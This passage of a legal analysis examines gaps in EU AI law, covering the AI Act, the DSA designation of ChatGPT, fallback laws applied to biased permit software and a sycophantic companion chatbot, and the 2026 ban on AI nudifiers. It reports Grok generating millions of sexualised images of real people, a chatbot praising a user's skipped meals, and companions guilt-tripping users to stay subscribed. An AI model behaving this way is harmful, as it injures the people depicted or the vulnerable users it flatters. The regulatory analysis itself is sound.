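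Lawyers disagree about what follows. Those who favour wide coverage can argue that the exception would be pointless if internal use never counted. On their reading, a model that writes the code for a company's search engine is covered, but one that plans office moves isn't. Their opponents can reply that a recital can't create a duty that isn't in the articles, and that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption seems to cover using one model to help build the next, which looks much like development, but it is harder to apply to a model that runs part of a service the public already uses.

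The Code covers more than the Act's text clearly does. According to Samwald and colleagues, a signatory's safety framework must take into account the models it is developing, selling "and/or using". The company must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points it sets in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount or a wider group of users gets access. It must do a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and again afterwards under certain conditions. A model that never goes on the market might therefore get only the lighter tests, unless their results prompt the company to do more. A company that hasn't signed the Code can rely on the narrower reading of the Act.

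### The broader duties of platform law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also uses the words "systemic risk", but the duties depend on a service's audience. They apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. After the latest decisions there are 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The DSA doesn't define systemic risk. Article 34 instead names four groups of harm that these services must assess:

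- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and media pluralism
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

The two laws lead to quite different results for the same harm.

| Harm | AI Act, for the most advanced models | DSA, for the largest services |
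|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Disputed | Named |
| False information about an election | Doubtful | Named |
| An unintended slant in answers about parties | Doubtful | Named, as a risk to elections |
| Environmental damage | Arguably covered, because advanced models use far more energy | Not named, but some scholars include it |

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the older law identifies systemic risk better. It doesn't require a service to be technically advanced or anyone to show an effect on the market. But this also makes the law vague. Critics they cite warn that an open list invites political pressure and bargaining between companies and regulators, and that experts from different disciplines can reach incompatible views of the same risk.

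The DSA regulates services, so it doesn't cover a model that isn't part of a designated service, and this left the status of chatbots unclear. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. At the time, the Commission said that large AI models could be covered if a designated service had integrated them. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT itself as a very large online search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it responds to users' questions partly by searching the web. The duties start in January 2027, about 15 months after OpenAI published a user count well over the threshold for designation.

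The designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the latest figure of 159.1 million includes only users of the search function, and many conversations involve no search. The Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate search from other conversations. OpenAI's statement in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* refers specifically to "ChatGPT search". Vermeulen and Lemoine compare the case with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messages. But they also see an argument that the chat function is a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment.

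From January, OpenAI clearly has to consider the slanted assistant's effect on elections if the assistant searches the web before it describes the parties. If it answers from its training alone, the company can argue that the duty doesn't apply. Users see the same kind of answer either way, so the stronger case is for assessing both.

The designation also lets approved researchers request data for studies of systemic risk, which could reveal harms that no user would notice. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites, which could weaken the press even if every summary is correct. Researchers could study political slant the same way, and OpenAI has more than enough users for them to detect an effect on one voter in 200.

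The Omnibus also determines which law comes first when AI is part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office alone enforces the AI Act there, but the European Union calls the DSA's risk assessments, countermeasures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that meets its DSA duties was already presumed to meet the corresponding duties for its models, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this approach only if the assessment considers how the platform and the model increase each other's risks. For instance, a recommendation system can show a model's biased answer to millions of people.

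Two teams within the Commission will have to work together to notice such effects, and the Omnibus makes this harder than necessary. The DSA team may ask the AI Office for its opinion. But under recital 32, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's DSA assessment revealed a breach of the AI Act, the AI Office would have to obtain the evidence again with its own powers unless OpenAI consented to its reuse. This rule protects companies from being fined over documents they handed over for another purpose, but it also slows down the authority best placed to understand the model.

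A service with fewer than 45 million EU users has none of these duties, even if similar services together reach far more people. For example, five assistants with the same slant and 40 million EU users each could reach up to 200 million people, and the DSA would not require any of the companies to assess the slant's effect on elections.

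## General safety, data protection and liability law as a fallback

A harm that no risk class covers can still be illegal. The AI Act has a few safeguards that don't depend, or don't appear to depend, on a system's risk class, and older laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. Two hypothetical cases show how far these laws reach.

In one case, a city scores applications for market-stall permits with AI. The software marks down applicants from districts where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, and an official approves nearly all of its recommendations. A trader doesn't get a permit and loses a season's income. In another case, an adult who worries about food talks for months to a text-based companion chatbot that praises every skipped meal. A doctor then diagnoses them with an eating disorder. Neither system is on the high-risk list.

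### The AI Act's own safeguards

Article 79 covers AI systems "presenting a risk", a term from general market surveillance law for products that can do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. It applies the term to health, safety and fundamental rights and doesn't refer to the high-risk class. An authority with sufficient reason to think that the permit software discriminates must therefore evaluate it.

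According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the authority evaluates whether the system complies with the AI Act and can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it only if it finds a breach. Almost the only requirement the permit software could breach is the duty to support staff AI literacy, and better-trained staff wouldn't change its scores. For the chatbot, the authority could also check compliance with the disclosure duty and the bans. Recital 157, listed with Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024), supports this narrow reading because it applies the procedure to high-risk systems, banned systems and systems that break the transparency rules.

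The evaluation can still be useful. If the authority identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the equality body and cooperate with it. The authority may also discover that the provider misclassified the system.

Article 82 is meant for cases where the rules turn out to be too weak. Its first paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 82* page, covers only "a high-risk AI system", although the article's heading, "Compliant AI systems which present a risk", is broader. If a high-risk system meets every requirement and still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the national authority must make the company remove the danger. The company must then correct every copy it has sold in the EU, and the Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified.

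An authority will therefore be able to demand changes to CV-sorting software that complies with dozens of rules, but not to software for handling permits, to which hardly any rules apply. Article 82 will also have little to apply to before December 2027, when the first systems become high-risk. It may never apply to some older systems, because of the exemption in Article 111(2) for systems already on the market.

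There is a good reason for the limit: if authorities could order changes to any lawful AI system, companies couldn't know in advance what the law required of them. But companies with high-risk systems face the same uncertainty, and the legislature accepted it there.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which sets out the general powers of market surveillance authorities, may go further for dangers to health. Article 74 of the AI Act extends it to AI systems. Under Article 16(1) of the regulation, an authority must act if a product breaks the rules or "is liable to compromise the health or safety of users" in foreseeable use. A companion chatbot could meet the second condition without breaking any rule.

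The chatbot's maker would object that the 2019 regulation gives way to more specific rules on the same subject, and that Articles 79 and 82 are such rules. The authority could answer that neither article covers compliant systems outside the high-risk class, so no more specific rule applies to them. The maker's reading seems slightly stronger, because the legislature had an obvious chance to include those systems in Article 82 and didn't.

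If the maker also developed the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot. The Office has the corrective powers in Article 16(3) of the 2019 regulation, backed by daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. But its exclusive role is to enforce obligations under the AI Act, so the maker could also argue that it has no obligation for the Office to enforce. None of this would help the trader, who isn't a user of the permit software and whose health isn't in danger.

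### The right to complain

A market surveillance authority that receives a complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act must take it "into account", according to Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). The article doesn't require the authority to investigate, decide or reply by a set date. Complainants have much stronger rights under the GDPR, which requires a data protection authority to tell them about progress within three months and lets them sue it if it doesn't.

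The AI Office accepts complaints about AI systems that it alone supervises, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* page excludes complaints about breaches of other EU or national laws. People must give their names, although staff and others who work with an AI company can report anonymously through a separate channel. The Office tells people if their complaint falls outside its remit and, if they agree, may pass it to a national authority. If the Office opens a case, it can close it by accepting binding commitments from the company. These must ensure compliance with the Act, but the Act doesn't entitle the company's users to compensation.

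Other complaints go to national authorities, and it may be hard to find the right one. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page lists contact points for only eight of the 27 EU countries, and three of those contact points are provisional. The page is undated, so it may not include recent appointments.

A complaint from the trader would fail for a simpler reason, because bias in permit software doesn't breach the AI Act.

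### Older laws that apply to AI

| Law | When it applies | Harm it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumers are likely to use the product | Danger to health and safety | Doesn't cover discrimination or lost money |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A machine alone makes an important decision about someone | Decisions that nobody has reviewed | Real human involvement takes a decision outside it |
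| GDPR, Article 35 | Use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Risks to people's rights and freedoms | The organisation assesses itself |
| Equality directives | Someone is worse off because of a protected characteristic | Discrimination | Several characteristics are protected only at work |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A business misleads or pressures consumers | Distorted consumer choices | Doesn't apply to a city's decisions on permits |

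**Product safety.** The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024. *Recital 166* of the AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes it as a safety net for product-related AI systems that aren't high-risk. Manufacturers must analyse a product's risks before they sell it, including any from its ability to learn and change. The regulation's recitals count mental health as part of health and specifically mention digitally connected products.

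If this regulation covers a companion chatbot, its maker must look for harm, a duty the AI Act doesn't impose. Coverage is unclear because the regulation defines a product as an "item". The maker would argue that an app without a physical object isn't an item. The user could reply that the definition includes items supplied as part of a service, and that the safety rules for a talking toy should still apply when the company sells the same conversation as an app. The user's reading fits the regulation's purpose better, but the wording leaves room for the maker's. Even if the regulation applies, the maker does the analysis itself, and no outside body has to check it before the sale.

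**Data protection.** Article 22 of the GDPR restricts important decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having a person sign off on each one. The EU's Court of Justice limited that tactic in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

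The trader can use this ruling because the official approves nearly all of the software's recommendations. A national law may still allow the city to decide this way, but it must include safeguards for the people affected, so the trader could expect a person to reconsider the application. In February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data, and that an algorithm's formula isn't enough. Article 22 is weak because it guarantees only a procedure, and the new official may look at the same score and refuse the permit again.

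Article 35 of the GDPR requires the city to assess the risks before it starts using the software. Recital 75 lists discrimination among the harms that data processing can cause, which supports the disputed view that the assessment must cover it. But the city could accept an assessment that only names the risk, without anyone comparing refusal rates.

The GDPR also entitles people to compensation when a breach harms them. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, which had estimated people's political leanings, the Court of Justice ruled that even minor distress can qualify, but that claimants must prove some actual damage beyond the breach itself.

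**Equality.** EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in access to self-employment, which should cover permits to run a market stall. It is less certain that the law covers permits to extend a house. The software doesn't use ethnicity, but marking down whole districts can still be indirect discrimination if the city can't justify it.

The trader doesn't have to prove all of this. Once a claimant presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. This helps claimants challenge opaque systems. In the Danfoss case of 1989, the Court of Justice ruled that if employees couldn't understand a pay system and women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to show that the system didn't discriminate. Courts have applied equality law to algorithms too. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's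 software for ranking riders was discriminatory because it penalised riders who missed a shift to strike in the same way as those who missed one for no good reason.

The trader's problem is getting the first facts. Suppose 60 people apply for stalls in this city.

| | Applicants | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Everyone else | 48 | 10 | 21% |

The refusal rate is twice as high for the minority, but there are few cases. If the 15 refusals fell at random, five or more would go to minority applicants about 13% of the time. If ten cities used the software and got the same results, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance in their combined results would be less than 1 in 100,000. A court doesn't need statistical proof to shift the burden, but the city would certainly argue that 60 cases are too few to show anything.

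The trader knows only about one refusal, and each city knows only about its own applicants. The software's provider might be able to see the whole pattern, but the AI Act does not require it to look. Ten cities also could not rely on Article 4a to pool their applicants' sensitive data, because the article forbids sharing it.

**Consumer protection.** The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that lead consumers to make choices they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission considers continuing to use a service to be one of those choices. An AI companion that makes users feel guilty for logging off to keep them subscribed could therefore break the directive. EU countries must give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation. In 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a consumer law case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for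 not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot invents facts. The company then offered to improve its warnings.

This law is better suited to a chatbot that manipulates people for money than to the one in the example, which may praise skipped meals because of a tendency to agree with users that is unrelated to any purchase.

### Compensation for injuries

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, does most to help the chatbot's user. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier ones, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. There will be arguments over which directive covers a chatbot that launched in 2024 and gets a new model in 2027,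 because a substantial modification can make an old product count as new.

| Covered | Left out |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Discrimination |
| Medically recognised damage to psychological health | Breaches of privacy |
| Damage to property, unless people use it only for work | Financial loss without any injury or damage |
| Destroyed or corrupted data, unless people use it for work | Damage to the defective product itself |

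Someone who suffers damage covered by the directive can also claim the resulting losses. If the eating disorder stops the user working, the manufacturer may have to pay for the lost wages. The directive doesn't help the trader, whose lost income resulted from a refusal rather than an injury. Only individuals can claim, and the directive exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

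The user must prove that the chatbot was defective, that the damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is for. The third point will be the hardest, because the user already worried about food before the first conversation. The directive makes proof easier in several ways:

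- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.
- It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

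The manufacturer can try to rebut all these presumptions.

The presumption based on safety requirements makes the AI Act's risk classes matter in liability law. From August 2028, the parents of a child injured by a high-risk talking toy may be able to show that the toymaker skipped part of the required risk management, and the court would then presume a defect. Those requirements don't apply to the chatbot, so its user would need another rule, perhaps the risk analysis under the General Product Safety Regulation, or would have to rely on the presumption for complex products. It can therefore be harder to win a case over an unlisted product than over a listed one that is just as dangerous.

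### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive for claims that product liability leaves out, including discrimination. Claimants would still have had to prove fault under national law, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, and this had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

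In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for it, called this a strategic mistake that would leave a "Wild West" benefiting large technology companies. Supporters of the directive also worried that a victim's chances of compensation would depend on the country, since each has its own rules on fault and evidence.

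Industry groups argued that the proposal was unnecessary because the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered the main dangers, and that companies needed time to adapt to both before the EU added a third law. Some governments also didn't want the EU to interfere with their civil law. The proposal would have harmonised so little civil law that differences between countries would have remained, which weakens the supporters' second argument.

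The trader lost less from the withdrawal than Voss's criticism suggests. The directive would have let courts order disclosure only for high-risk systems, and permit software isn't one. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove, and it always required a breach of duty. The directive would mostly have helped people harmed by systems that the AI Act already regulates strictly, such as job applicants rejected by CV-sorting software. In a 2024 study for Parliament's research service, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker recommended extending it to more kinds of AI and to other software. That would have done more to address harms that fall between the categories.

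### Where the two cases end

| Law | Refused permit | Eating disorder |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | An authority can investigate but can't order fairer scores | The same, unless the chatbot broke a ban or a disclosure duty |
| Market surveillance law | No help | An authority may be able to order changes |
| General product safety law | No help | Duty to analyse the risk and power to order a recall, if it covers apps |
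| GDPR | Review by a person, an explanation and perhaps compensation | Help only if the company misused personal data |
| Equality law | Compensation, if the trader can show a pattern | No help |
| Consumer law | No help | Perhaps compensation, if the company misled or pressured the user |
| Product liability law | No help | Compensation, if the user can show a defect and its effect |

The trader's quickest remedy, which the table omits, is to appeal against the refused permit under national administrative law. A court can annul a refusal that the city can't justify. A successful appeal may fix one application but leave the software unchanged for the next applicant. Under the four-part test, the permit case has laws, authorities and remedies, but the duty to look for bias depends on the disputed reading of Article 35 of the GDPR.

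The user is left with a claim for compensation that could succeed but would be expensive, because experts would have to separate the chatbot's influence from other influences in the user's life. The duty to look for harm is also uncertain, because it depends on whether an app counts as an "item".

### Whether the remedies are good enough

Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, argue that the Act leaves central regulatory tasks to providers "without adequate oversight or effective mechanisms for redress". They trace the problem to how the Act was drafted. In 2019 the Commission's expert group asked it to consider new rules to ensure effective redress. The 2021 proposal imposed duties on companies but gave no rights to the people their systems affect. Parliament later pushed for remedies, but kept the proposal's basis in product safety law.

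*Recital 170* of the AI Act states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". On this view, the Act needs no compensation rules of its own because they would only duplicate existing ones. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* adds a practical reason for leaving most systems to existing law, which is that authorities have limited resources and would have less time for dangerous systems if they also had to police spam filters and video games. Teichmann also points out that even a fully compliant high-risk system keeps some risk that the law accepts, so its victims need the existing remedies too.

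Smuha and Yeung are right about the Act itself. Article 85 gives people little more than a right to submit a complaint, and the right to an explanation covers only uses listed in the Act. But they were criticising the 2024 text, and the European Union has since given equality bodies access to documents on more systems, though there may be no such documents for permit software.

Recital 170 is more convincing for injuries, at least once products fall under the new directive. It is much less convincing for discrimination, where a remedy exists but the trader needs evidence that nobody clearly had to collect. The trader also has less help in court. A consumer organisation can bring a collective lawsuit for users of a dangerous chatbot, but not for someone applying for a business permit, who isn't a consumer. A non-profit group could still represent the trader in a GDPR claim, and in some countries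 an equality body could also sue.

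## How a gap is closed: the 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images

The trader and the chatbot's user have to rely on older laws, but the EU changed the AI Act itself to address another harm. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

Tools that "undress" people in photographs, often called nudifiers, are much older than the ban. DeepNude, a program that turned pictures of clothed women into fake nudes, appeared in June 2019, and its maker withdrew it within days after a public outcry. Others soon replaced it. In 2023, pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make nude pictures of more than 20 local girls. A youth court sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation in 2024, but it did not deal with the company that supplied the app.

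### Grok on X

On 29 December 2025 the social network X added a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children, and that Grok posted the results publicly. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people in images on 14 January.

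The best-known estimate of the scale comes from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). It took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million.

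CCDH also estimated that 23,338 images showed children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 posted ones, so this estimate is based on only about 101 images. From sampling error alone, the true number could be about 19,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't account for any mistakes by the classifier.

The sampling error in the total of 3 million is tiny, and interpreting the total is the bigger problem. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH didn't look at the original photographs or prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. CCDH's examples also included women and children in bikinis, which matters for the ban. The *New York Times* separately made a narrower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

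### What the existing laws did about it

| Law | What it offered | Why it didn't stop suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, disclosure duties | Marks on AI-made images | They started in August 2026, and a marked fake nude still humiliates the person in it |
| AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Assessment of systemic risks | Much smaller models can undress people too, so the risk is hardly specific to advanced ones |
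| Digital Services Act | Duties to assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence | The strongest duties cover only the largest services |
| GDPR | A ban on using someone's photograph without a legal basis | Authorities have to pursue operators one by one, often outside the EU |
| Criminal law | Punishment for people who make or share some of the images | It mainly targets users |

X is large enough to be subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties, which allowed the Commission to open a formal investigation into Grok under that law in January 2026. Ireland's data protection authority opened one under the GDPR in February.

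Most nudifiers are small websites, though. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, criticize the EU's rules for acting only after the harm, relying on victims to find and report the images, setting no fixed deadline for removal, and saving the strongest duties for the largest platforms. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom they describe as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" is a broad category here. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images live on a site, and another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudifier next to the politician's biography or portrait.

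Criminal law comes closest to treating the images themselves as wrongful. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires EU countries to punish people who make and publish sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. But countries have until June 2027 to comply, and the offence doesn't cover someone who makes an image but doesn't publish it. A supplier might be guilty of helping a user commit a crime, but a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the supplier meant to help.

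None of these laws clearly forbade companies from offering a nudifier. The AI Act's original eight bans didn't either, because they concern systems that manipulate, score, profile or identify people, while a nudifier just makes a picture that its user asked for.

### How the ban became law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, about a month before the Grok feature appeared, without such a ban. In March 2026 the Council and Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions, and they reached a deal on 7 May. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Omnibus, with leading the effort.

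Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council did so on 29 June. Those votes are a poor measure of support for the ban itself, because the same text postponed the high-risk duties and moved machinery to Section B. The law took effect on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to make their systems comply with the ban.

### The test for providers

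Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law permits making it, for example in a police investigation or a test of a system's safeguards.

Many general image generators could produce such material if nobody prevented it, so a ban on every capable system would have covered much of the industry. Article 5(1a) narrows the ban on supply with three questions:

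1. Is making this material the system's intended purpose? If so, the provider may not supply it.
2. If not, is the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, which users can get without significant technical modification? If it isn't, the ban doesn't apply.
3. If it is, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the result and correct misuse that people observe or report? If it doesn't, the provider may not supply it.

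The European Union gives examples of safeguards in recital 12, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Because the state of the art changes, a filter that is adequate in 2026 could be inadequate in 2028.

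Grok, as it worked in early January 2026, would probably have failed at the third question. Its maker could say that Grok was for general use, but thousands of people were getting similar results with plain requests. Limiting the feature to paying users wouldn't have helped, because Grok would still have made the images for them. The technical limits of 14 January were at least the right kind of measure.

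This part of the test also gives providers a reason to look for the harm, one that providers of companion chatbots lack. A provider can't show that its safeguards work without trying to get round them.

The operator of a site built to undress people in photographs can use a different defence, that the site's purpose is to make images of people who agreed. Under Recital 12, such a system needs a reliable way to collect the depicted person's consent and to demonstrate it. A box ticked by the uploader doesn't meet this requirement, because the uploader is often not the person in the photograph.

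### Users, and what stays outside

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that generates a nude image by accident doesn't break it, even if the provider should have installed better filters.

The Act exempts purely personal use, so someone who secretly uses AI at home to make a nude image of a colleague from a photograph is probably outside the ban on use, although the company that supplied the tool may be breaking the ban on supply. Whether the user has committed a crime depends on national law, which may treat making an image differently from sharing it. Publishing or selling the images would be harder to call personal use.

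The ban also leaves out certain images:

- cartoons and physically impossible bodies
- nudes that don't show an identifiable person
- images of someone who gave explicit consent
- partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity
- edits to an existing intimate image that don't expose more of the body or change the sexual activity, such as a new background

The exclusion of partly nude images is the most surprising, given what prompted the ban. A realistic picture of a real woman in a bikini she never wore is outside Article 5(1)(ba) unless it exposes, for example, her buttocks or nipples. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes bikini pictures of politicians, singers and schoolchildren. EU criminal law defines child sexual abuse material by sexual conduct or the depiction of sexual organs, so some of the children's pictures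 may be outside point (bb) as well. CCDH's total therefore doesn't show how many of the estimated 3 million images the ban would have prevented.

The EU limited the ban because it wanted to restrict free expression no more than necessary, and a ban on pictures in swimwear could have applied to clothes shops that let customers try on a bikini virtually. But the legislature could have protected those shops by requiring consent, as it did for nudes. The GDPR still applies to the excluded images, as does the Digital Services Act on the largest platforms.

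Another doubtful case is a model that anyone can download. The ban covers AI systems, and a model without an interface isn't one. A company that builds a nudifier on such a model is clearly covered, but the model's developer may not be. Shultz and colleagues recommended in October that the rules also cover misuse of open models and the pages that direct people to nudifiers.

### The first days of the ban

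*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported on 2 December that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They were tested with a photorealistic image of someone who doesn't exist, to avoid harming a real person. None of the ten rejected the image because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

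This is strong evidence of weak safeguards but doesn't quite prove a breach, because a person who doesn't exist isn't identifiable and can't refuse consent. A site might in theory treat photographs of real people differently, though it is hard to see how it would tell them apart. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either to see fully how the sites process photographs or to have a protected way to test them with images donated by real people. Donors would consent to the test, so the resulting nudes would be lawful. But if a tester could upload a donor's picture and get a nude by ticking a box, that would show that the site doesn't seek consent from the person pictured.

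The tenth site, which operates under Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It isn't clear whether an authority was involved.

The European Commission took its first published step under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services. This makes sense because a handful of app stores and search engines are easier to find than the operators of small websites, but a request for information doesn't close a site. The Commission is also consulting on draft guidelines about the ban until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet have its final view of what counts as an adequate safeguard.

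National authorities are responsible for most nudifiers, and some countries aren't ready. The Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026) complained on the ban's first day that Austria still hadn't named a competent authority. Austria therefore now has the law that the four-part test requires, but not the authority. Three days are too few to judge enforcement, but a company that breaks the ban risks the Act's heaviest fines only if somebody investigates it.

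### The ordinary way to change the lists

The AI Act has its own procedure for keeping up with new harms. Under Article 112(1), the Commission must assess once a year whether to change the bans in Article 5 or the high-risk uses in Annex III, and report its findings to Parliament and the Council. The steps that can follow are different for Article 5 and Annex III.

**A new ban.** The Commission can't add one itself. It has to propose a law, which Parliament and the Council must adopt.

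Under Article 7, the Commission can add a new high-risk use to one of the eight existing areas of Annex III through a delegated act. The use must pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. Article 7 sets eleven criteria for judging that risk, including how many people the system could harm and how badly, whether those people can avoid or reverse its results, whether it has already caused harm, and whether EU law already offers effective protection. Once the Commission adopts the act, Parliament or the Council has three months to block it, or six if either extends the period.

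**Adding a new area** also requires a law. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must evaluate the need for new areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

To add motor insurance by delegated act, the Commission would have to compare the harm to a driver who pays too much with the harm to a patient whose life insurance is too expensive. EIOPA's opinion on insurers' existing duties would count against adding it. Nudifiers would have needed a new area on the high-risk list, as companion chatbots probably would. But the list would have been the wrong place for nudifiers, because companies could still have sold them with good documentation.

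It is also unclear when the Commission can start using Article 7. The article is in a section of the Act that the Omnibus postponed to December 2027 for listed uses, yet Article 97 gives the Commission the Article 7 power from August 2024. Article 97 seems the better guide, because a yearly review would make little sense if the Commission couldn't act on it for years.

### The first review

The Council received the first review, the European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l’article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026), on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force, although Article 112 requires a review every year. Parliament and the Council had agreed on the new bans 13 days earlier, so the review can't have prompted them. The Omnibus became law two months after the Council received the review, without adding any use to Annex III.

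| | The ban on intimate images | The ordinary route for a new high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| What started it | The Grok images, from 29 December 2025 | A yearly review, first delivered in May 2026 |
| Time to a political decision | Just over four months | No decision to add a use by July 2026 |
| Time from decision to law | Under three months | Three to six months for objections, after drafting and consultation |
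| When companies must comply | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the earliest |

In principle, the ordinary route is fairly quick. If the Commission had sent Parliament and the Council a delegated act with its first review, and neither had objected, the act would have taken effect between August and November 2026. The slow part is deciding that a use belongs on the list, and Article 7 doesn't require the Commission to decide.

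### Adaptation or scandal

The speed of the ban supports the view that the system adapts. The ban applied 11 months after the Grok images began to spread, while the AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to adoption. The EU had also acted against the harm before the Grok scandal, when it agreed in 2024 to make publishing such images a crime. The scandal shifted the target from the people who share the images to the companies that supply the tools.

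But more than seven years passed between DeepNude and the ban. The EU left nudifiers out of the original AI Act when it finished the law in 2024, even though newspapers had already reported on Almendralejo. The timing in 2026 was also lucky, because the Omnibus was already under negotiation and had to pass quickly to postpone the high-risk duties. Without it, the Commission would have had to propose a separate law and persuade Parliament and the Council to make time for it.

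One case can't settle whether the scandal was necessary for the ban or only sped it up, but it does suggest which harms this route suits. Anyone can see what is wrong with a fake nude, and the victims included people whom journalists and politicians knew. Biased permit software and a slanted chatbot do harm that no single case reveals. Harms like these are unlikely to cause a scandal until someone has measured them, so closing those gaps depends much more on the yearly review.

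## Whether other countries' laws leave the same gaps

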